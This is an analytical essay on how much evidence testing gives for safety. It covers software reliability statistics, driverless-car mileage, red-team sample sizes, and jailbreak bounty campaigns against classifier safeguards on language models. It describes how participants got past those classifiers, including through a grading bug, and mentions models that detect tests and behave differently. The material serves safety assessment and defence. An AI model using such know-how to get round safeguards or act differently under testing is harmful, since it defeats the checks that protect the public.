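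Testing can't easily rule out shared failures either. If they occur once in ten million hours, a tester would probably see none in a century of continuous testing. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rates of a camera and a radar, which assumes that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept that assumption for the physical breakdown of hardware when the components have separate housings and power supplies, but not for design faults.

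They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the 10⁻⁹ target takes about 1.3 years. Simulation gives car developers some of this advantage, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving. Heavy use makes the problem worse. If a language model answers a billion requests a day, limiting it to one harmful answer a day requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per request.

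Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a 1 per cent chance of running another 99,000. A study of large software systems found that about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. Any one of these faults is almost harmless, but a system with thousands of them will fail regularly, each time in a way nobody has seen before.

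One response is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000.

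### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 per cent confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

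These distances assume no failures. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, but estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would still take about 125 million miles at the reported human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that driverless cars cause few enough deaths and injuries.

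Ten years later, a commercial fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, though mostly while carrying passengers after release. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

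| Claim | Evidence | Does the mileage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes with injuries | About 183, against 1,024 expected of human drivers | Yes |
| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | About 3, against 58 expected | Yes |
| Fewer deaths than the US average | About 3 deaths expected over this distance at the 2013 rate | Not at 95 per cent confidence |
| Less than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | About 11 million hours at 25 mph, out of 30 million needed | No |
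| No worse in any type of crash | 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected | Not for head-on crashes |

The second row is strong evidence because even the 95 per cent upper limit for three crashes over this distance is about a seventh of the human rate. For deaths, a record with none would still fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's condition, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The last row matters because EU approval requires that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario. Nine head-on crashes against 13 is a good sign, but the difference could be due to chance.

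Other analyses also found fewer injuries or crashes with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the 82 per cent in Waymo's newest data. The overall rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower, but this varied from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

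The comparison with human drivers is imperfect. People don't report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards to correct for this for injuries in general, but has no such correction for serious injuries. When it cannot get a police report, it marks the crash's severity as unknown. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The mileage supports claims about those roads and the mix of software versions that drove on them.

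### How much a clean red-team result should change someone's mind

Kaur uses the same arithmetic for language models but asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific possibilities. Either the model has an elevated harm rate p_u, or it has an acceptable rate p_s, which is a fraction r of the elevated one. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a risk. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is

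Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the test result leaves the odds unchanged. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model was unsafe should lower it to about 43 per cent.

The result depends heavily on which two failure rates the tester compares. In the running example, the 1,000 clean runs reduce the odds of a 0.3 per cent failure rate by a factor of 4.5 if the alternative is 0.15 per cent, and by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a system that never fails. A developer who only has to keep the harm rate below a limit needs fewer prompts than one who has to distinguish a model from another that is only twice as safe.

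If the developer wants to multiply the odds by some threshold τ or less, such as 0.1, the number of prompts must be at least

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

Kaur calculates the following sample sizes for r = 0.5. The second row uses the rule of three, so it doesn't depend on r.

| Aim of the clean test | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
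| Keep an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, failure-free testing has to cut those odds by a factor of 100 to justify release.

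Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent prompts are feasible. Under that assumption, a benchmark run with no failures cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. A developer with an automated attacker and judge might run more prompts, but it would have to show that the prompts are close to independent and that the judge detects the harm. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers raises the measured failure rate, which makes a result with no failures more informative about that broader kind of failure. This arithmetic does not hold if the model detects the test and behaves differently, because more prompts then show only how it behaves during tests.

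### When one failure outweighs a clean result

For exactly one harmful answer in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

With r = 0.5, the harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while the remaining clean answers reduce them. A clean sheet and a single failure have equal weight when the elevated harm rate is about

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

One failure and no failures are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of 0.13 per cent for 520 prompts, and 0.07 per cent for the 1,000 runs of the running example. At lower rates, one failure is stronger evidence. At 0.01 per cent, for example, one failure in 520 prompts is 26 times as strong as no failures, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

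At a harm rate of 1 per cent, a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure, and both results favour the safer model. A model with that harm rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so a single one suggests that the true rate is lower. A single failure therefore refutes the claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, but it may be consistent with a claim about how often the model does so.

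For the most dangerous kinds of help, the first claim may be the one that matters. Kaur notes that a reproduced failure is good evidence that the model can produce the answer, while a clean result on ordinary prompts is almost no evidence that it can't.

### How far existing test suites reach

Kaur also calculated what eight widely used test suites could show, given their size. A model that gave no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts would have an upper limit on its harm rate of 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, would give a limit of 0.14 per cent. Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. None is large enough to do the same for a model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, which would pass AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

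Comparing two models takes more data. If one model has a harm rate of 1 per cent and another has a rate of 0.5 per cent, a test with AdvBench would detect the difference only 23 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures describe the size of the suites, and the harm rates are assumptions. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. One checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test.

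Runs provide even less information when their prompts are similar. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within each group have correlation ρ, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 1,000 runs were ten situations with 100 variations each, even a ρ of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 92 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3 per cent to roughly 3 per cent.

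Published results don't always allow this correction. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses per prompt. Kaur points out that readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes fail, but not the share of responses that fail, which is closer to what users experience.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries to test whether the benchmarks resemble real use. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, which is expected because their prompts were written to be harmful. It doesn't show whether they resemble real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. For harms that require a deliberate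 attack, the most relevant part of the operational profile is therefore missing.

### How well a test separates safe models from unsafe ones

A test can also provide strong evidence with few trials if safe and unsafe models respond to it very differently. Kaur measures this by comparing q₁, the probability that a trial produces harm from an unsafe model, with q₀, the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one. The evidence from one clean trial, in bits, is

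κ = | log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)] |

Each bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a trial finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, a single trial that finds none gives 3.17 bits and divides the odds by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the trial instead finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, even five trials without a failure give slightly less evidence than the single trial in the first case.

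The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. The tester also needs to know how often the attack works on models that are safe enough. An expert attack campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts that build on one another.

### Can earlier evidence reduce the amount of testing?

Developers usually know something about their system before testing it, and a common reply to these figures is that they should be able to use that knowledge. Conservative Bayesian inference allows this and requires only that the assessor state, before testing, how confident they are that the failure rate meets some engineering goal. The calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with that statement.

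Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let b be the higher rate that the safety case must rule out. In the worst case, the system either fails at exactly ε or at a rate just above b, since these possibilities make clean runs least helpful. After n clean runs, the odds that the system meets the requirement are at least

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]ⁿ

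Suppose the developer must show a failure rate of no more than 0.1 per cent and is already 90 per cent confident that it is no more than 0.01 per cent. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 830 clean runs raise them to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three would require 2,995 clean runs. The 1,000 clean runs in the running example would therefore be enough for this developer, although without the prior they support only a limit of 0.3 per cent.

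The prior provides 90 of the 95 percentage points of final confidence. With a prior confidence of 50 per cent, the developer would need about 3,270 clean runs, more than under the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that an observer who wants great confidence after a feasible test has to begin with strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need a scientific foundation.

They consider several foundations. Engineers can keep the design simple, change a trusted product in small steps, or prove that parts of it meet their specification. All of these are harder to apply to a large neural network, which is complex and has no complete specification to prove anything against. That leaves the developer's record with earlier products. If n products made by the same process all met the goal, and the assessor began with no opinion about the process, the probability that the next one will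 meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight earlier products that all met the goal of 0.01 per cent would justify the 90 per cent prior in the example. But showing that each one met the goal takes about 30,000 failure-free runs. Customer use may provide those runs at no extra cost, as long as the developer would have noticed any failures. The new product must also be similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The developer also can't use the same 1,000 runs both to justify the prior and to test the new product.

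The difficulty grows as the target gets stricter. For the EU's indicative level, 90 per cent prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour would cut the failure-free driving required from 30 million hours to about 8.3 million. But the developer would need 300 million failure-free hours to show that even one earlier car had met that lower rate.

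## When a failed attack campaign counts as evidence of safety

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the danger. If only one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will almost never enter it, but an attacker who knows it can succeed every time. Many researchers who test safeguards therefore measure how much skill, time and money it takes to find a way through. By that measure, a failed attack campaign can be evidence of safety, because if skilled people competing for a large cash prize fail for long enough, most real attackers should fail too.

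### From effort to expected harm

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person without expertise who wanted a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in the field and still produces detailed, correct answers.

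Attackers have limited time to find such a jailbreak. Someone who expects the model to save two weeks of work has no reason to spend two months breaking its safeguards. If experts need 50 hours, novices will probably need far longer, and many will give up.

But people can copy a jailbreak. Once somebody posts one online, later attackers pay almost nothing, however much the first one spent. The developer therefore also has to notice the jailbreak and block it before anyone has used it long enough to cause serious harm. As a rough formula:

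share of time with an open jailbreak ≈ new jailbreaks per day × days needed to notice and block each one

If a public jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer takes three days to block each one, attackers have a working jailbreak 10 per cent of the time. Red teaming provides evidence about how often jailbreaks will appear, but the developer needs separate evidence about how quickly it can block them.

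### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month attempt to get past them.

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction, and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part. A grading program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high. Together, the participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

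None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail level, and none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. The classifiers would also have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which is far too strict for a commercial product.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as success, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The detailed results support this objection. Even the hardest question had four reports with a half-detail answer, so the participants could have answered all ten by pooling their work. Sharma and colleagues respond with a simplified model in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting detailed help with each step of a process. For ten independent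 steps, the chance of getting detailed help with all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They stress that the model is only illustrative, and an attacker who collected several jailbreaks could do better.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let participants receive some further text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier, but a real attacker would have benefited from it. In its later safeguards report, Anthropic accepts jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

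In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about both tests, 339 participants got past the first question and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000 in all.

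The two tests used different classifiers and questions, so the second result does not refute the first. But it does show that a record of no successful attacks can be fragile evidence of safety.

The four successful participants each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. The average across all 339 participants was about 11 hours, so most of them probably stopped long before 33 hours, and some might have succeeded if they had continued. In the earlier test, the average was about 26 hours per active participant. A campaign totaling thousands of hours may therefore include few attempts long enough to succeed. A safety case should report the total hours and how many people kept trying for 10, 50 or 100 hours.

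### How the tests supported the release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) presents this as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stricter level but could not rule it out, because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests. Level 3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability.

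Anthropic judged that it could not put a confident number on the risk. It interpreted the standard as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and place significant obstacles along them. The public challenge was central evidence that such obstacles existed. Anthropic also relied on its ability to respond to jailbreaks, and said it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. To learn about jailbreaks early, it offered up to $26,000 for each universal one, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours.

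From this evidence Anthropic concluded that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over a 60-day weapons project, that could still mean six to twelve days of open access. Whether this is tolerable depends on how attackers work. The gaps between jailbreaks will hold attackers back if they need continual advice as problems come up, but matter much less if they can save up their questions and get a complete plan in one day. Anthropic thinks attackers are far more likely to need continual advice, but acknowledges that it is uncertain.

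The system Anthropic released also differed from the one that people had attacked. The challenge tested classifiers for chemical weapons, while the released classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, were smaller, and were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic therefore replayed attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 per cent of them, compared with 93.1 per cent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were no weaker against old attacks, but it can't show how well they would block attacks designed to beat them.

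Anthropic partly filled this gap with a bug bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, that paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated safety system for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them.

Anthropic's other reply was that a jailbreak often makes the model less useful. In a small trial, 24 people with a science background but no biology experience tried to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. Because the trial could detect the benefit of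 a model without safeguards, the jailbreak group's result is some evidence for Anthropic's claim despite the small numbers.

It applies to only one jailbreak, however. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that two others reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. They warn that attackers can probably develop jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

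### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for developers who want a numerical estimate. Its hypothetical developer must show that an AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each person got answered against the hours spent evading safeguards. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as opening a new account after a ban, and extends the curves to longer periods.

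The next step is to convert time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards reduce the harm by delaying the attacker. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q useful requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days. The chance of success that used to come after r/Q days now comes later:

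p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000. With an unguarded model, each has no chance of success before day 20 and a 10 per cent chance from then on. Safeguards delay this by 40 days, to day 60. If 30 per cent of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5 per cent for 60, the safeguards cut expected deaths from 300 a year to 50. The developer then subtracts the deaths expected if the model did not exist, because the safety case concerns only the risk the model adds.

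The number of expected deaths depends as much on how long attackers would persist as on how many hours the red team spent. If 15 per cent of attackers would persist for 60 days, the expected deaths would be 150 instead of 50. Red-team exercises don't measure attackers' persistence, so Clymer and colleagues would ask threat experts to estimate it. They describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend cautious assumptions.

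Clymer and colleagues also model what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Attackers who have already started still need time to finish, so the risk rises gradually. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, which would leave enough time for a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month. They assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, though a widely reported one might attract more. The method doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

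Its main advantage over Anthropic's report is that a critic can challenge each assumption separately. The case requires, for example, that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that red teamers are more competent on average than novice attackers. If any of these is wrong, the developer can change the corresponding input and see how much the estimate changes.

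### How the required effort has changed

Government testers have seen the effort needed to break safeguards rise sharply for some models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Breaking the second system's safeguards took over seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort.

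The improvement is uneven across kinds of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about five hours of expert work for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A safety case that cites expert hours should give them separately for each kind of harm. The institute also found only a very weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder to break.

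The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. When a developer's own campaign finds none, it is most likely because the testers lacked enough time or skill. Developers can accept this and still argue that seven hours of expert work is a serious barrier to a novice. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

### Would the same testers have broken a weak system?

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the testers would also have failed against an unsafe system. Kaur's measure of how well a test separates safe models from unsafe ones quantifies this, but using it requires estimating how often the test exposes an unsafe model. Developers can estimate this by having the same team attack a control system with known weaknesses.

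*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a comparison of this kind, in which one team attacked four models in the same way. The team broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but could not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two successes make the two failures more informative because they show that the team could break a commercial model, though not that it would have found a flaw that costs $20,000 to discover. A good control therefore has weaknesses about as hard to find as those the developer is worried about.

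In a closer match, Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers with similar bounties. A high-risk attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Classifier version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
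| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None with detail similar to an unguarded model |
| Production version, 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. For comparison, the earlier design had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a campaign of 198,000 queries would yield about 1.1 on average, and none 32 per cent of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak therefore reduces the odds that the production version is as weak as the earlier design by a factor of about three at most. For high-risk attacks, the earlier design would have yielded about 3.7 on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none.

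These calculations simplify by treating every query as equally likely to find a jailbreak. The bounties also differed in some of their questions and rewards, and the classifiers protected different models. Even so, the calculations suggest that the production version is probably better, but that 1,736 hours is too little to be confident of this.

The evidence that each jailbreak now takes more work is weaker than the evidence that jailbreaks have become rarer. The only high-risk attack on the production version took 30 hours, while universal jailbreaks of the earlier design took 27 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four versions. But the minimum of one attack will usually be longer than the minimum of 13, even if the typical attack takes equally long.

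In the running example, the developer could use the unrepaired system, which failed 60 times in 1,000 runs, as a control by putting it through the 1,000 new runs as well. If it fails about as often as before, the repaired system's clean result is informative. If it also passes, the new runs are too easy.

### Are hired attackers like real ones?

Bounty participants have some advantages over real attackers. In Anthropic's public challenge, they learned from a grading program whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker could find out only by following the instructions in the answer, which is slow and may be dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and block new attacks. Anthropic argues that both differences made the challenge a harder test for the classifiers than real conditions.

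Other differences favour real attackers. Participants in the first test had no financial reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The organisers selected people partly for their ethical judgement and set the questions in advance. A real attacker may care more about the result than about $15,000, and may need answers that are easier to extract than those in the test.

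Clymer and colleagues suggest that, to make red teamers try harder, the developer should hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large bonuses for success, and give them no shares in the company. The red teamers should also have every resource available to a novice, including jailbreaks sold on the black market.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a government with large resources and secret expertise. Anthropic and Clymer et al. limit their arguments to people with little expertise, so their conclusions hold despite this objection but don't extend to such governments. Barnett and Thiergart add that a government may have little use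 for a model that is no better than its own experts, though this becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

The number of attackers also matters. In the public challenge, 4 of the 339 participants who passed the first question answered all eight. At the same rate, 10,000 people of similar skill and persistence would produce about 118 successes. If even one of them publishes the jailbreak, comparing the average red teamer with the average attacker is no longer enough to show that the model is safe. Anthropic replies that somebody would probably report a widely shared jailbreak, and that an attacker who kept one secret would have to find it well before the bounty hunters did. This is plausible, but the safety case then depends on detection and response as well as on the failed campaign. With Claude Fable 5, for example, the bug bounty missed the jailbreak that surfaced after release.

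### Does automation make past hours a poor guide?

Hours of human effort are a useful measure only while attackers work by hand. In the bounty for the two-stage classifiers, no participant found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers can also use AI to search for weaknesses, and CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) discusses AI systems trained to do this.

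Automation could greatly weaken a safety case. In the invented example, safeguards lengthen an attack from 20 days to 60 and reduce expected deaths from 300 a year to 50. If automation cuts the extra 40 days to four, the attack takes 24 days. Nearly everyone willing to spend 20 days would probably spend 24, so the same safeguards would lose most of their benefit.

Developers reply that they too can use automation to generate new attacks, retrain the classifiers on them and repeat the tests. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working after release so that the risk estimate reflects new attack methods. In its safeguards report, Anthropic expected both attackers and defenders to adapt and left open which side would gain more.

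Measuring effort in money helps because a single figure can cover human work, computing time and paid access to other models, and can be compared directly with what attackers can afford. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. Such a person could easily afford a jailbreak that costs under $300, like the two in FAR.AI's comparison. If a model withstands the attacks, the safety case should state how much the testers spent, which tools they used and when, and the developer should repeat the test when better tools appear.

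## Relying on monitoring after release

Engineers who rely on monitoring accept that no set of tests will include every dangerous situation, so some failures will appear only after release. They conclude that a safety case should state in advance which observations would prove it wrong, and that the developer should watch for those observations as long as the system is in service.

### UL 4600 and its safety performance indicators

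UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out this view in the most detail. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard's approach as claim-based, meaning that it prescribes the topics a safety case must address. Developers have a lot of freedom in how they address them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, and that the safety case itself determines what is acceptable. A developer could use that freedom to write a case that nothing can contradict, which is one reason indicators matter.

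A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer must treat the claim as false. According to Edge Case Research (2020), developers use the indicators to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

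| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 50 km/h, the car avoids hitting pedestrians who cross in plain view |
| Assumption beneath it | The car recognises them at least 30 metres away in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Indicator | Share of encounters in which recordings show that the car recognised the pedestrian later than that |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 |

A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, including a short delay before the brakes act, so 30 metres leaves a margin. Suppose the fleet passes 200,000 pedestrians in a week and recognises 35 of them late. The threshold rate would give about 20 late recognitions, and 35 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 500. The developer therefore has good evidence that the assumption is false, even though every car stopped in time. The 1,000 test runs in the running example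 could not have shown this, because at that rate they would probably contain no late recognitions.

Late recognition is a leading indicator because it warns developers before anyone is hurt. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The standard also requires developers to record which version of the system produced the data, so that good results from old software don't hide a problem in a new version.

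A claim can fail without its indicator detecting the failure. If the car recognises a pedestrian at 40 metres but wrongly predicts that she will stay on the kerb, it may hit her while the indicator stays at zero. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in an open world, and that a warning may come too late for engineers to act on. They propose a further monitor for crashes that no lower-level indicator preceded, which would reveal a gap in the indicators, but only after a crash.

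A European Commission paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, tested how well several leading indicators predict crashes. It used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The best result in the summary was for the distance to the vehicle ahead. On this measure, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

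That is a useful result, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose a threshold flags 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash. The developer would get 25,000 false alarms for each crash flagged. Such an indicator is better for spotting a change in the fleet's average than for judging individual events. The study also looked at human drivers, and an automated car may have different warning signs.

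### Koopman's argument from many rare situations

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, UL 4600's main author, argued that finding and fixing failures may never make a car safe enough, because rare situations may be so numerous that fixing the failures already seen barely lowers the risk. The invented figures below compare two cars that meet a dangerous surprise equally often.

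| | Car A: 10 kinds of surprise | Car B: 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises of all kinds | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Seen in 30 million test miles | About 30, each kind about three times | About 30, nearly all different |
| Risk removed by repairing every kind seen | About 95% | About 0.03% |

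Both developers could report 30 failures found and 30 repaired. Only the repeats tell them apart, which is the point of the Good–Turing estimate.

Koopman's argument is usually made against relying on tests, but it also implies limits on what monitoring can achieve. After a billion miles in service, the developer of Car B would have repaired about 1,000 kinds of surprise and removed 1 per cent of the risk. If each repair also fixed similar situations, and so dealt with 100 kinds at once, the repairs made over a billion miles would remove about 63 per cent of the risk. Koopman concludes that cars must cope with novelty and notice when they don't understand a situation, so that they can act cautiously.

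Nobody knows how closely failures in real traffic resemble Car B's. Researchers found many very rare faults in older software, which suggests that very long tails do occur. A developer who claims that its car is closer to Car A should be able to show that most failures in service are repeats of earlier ones.

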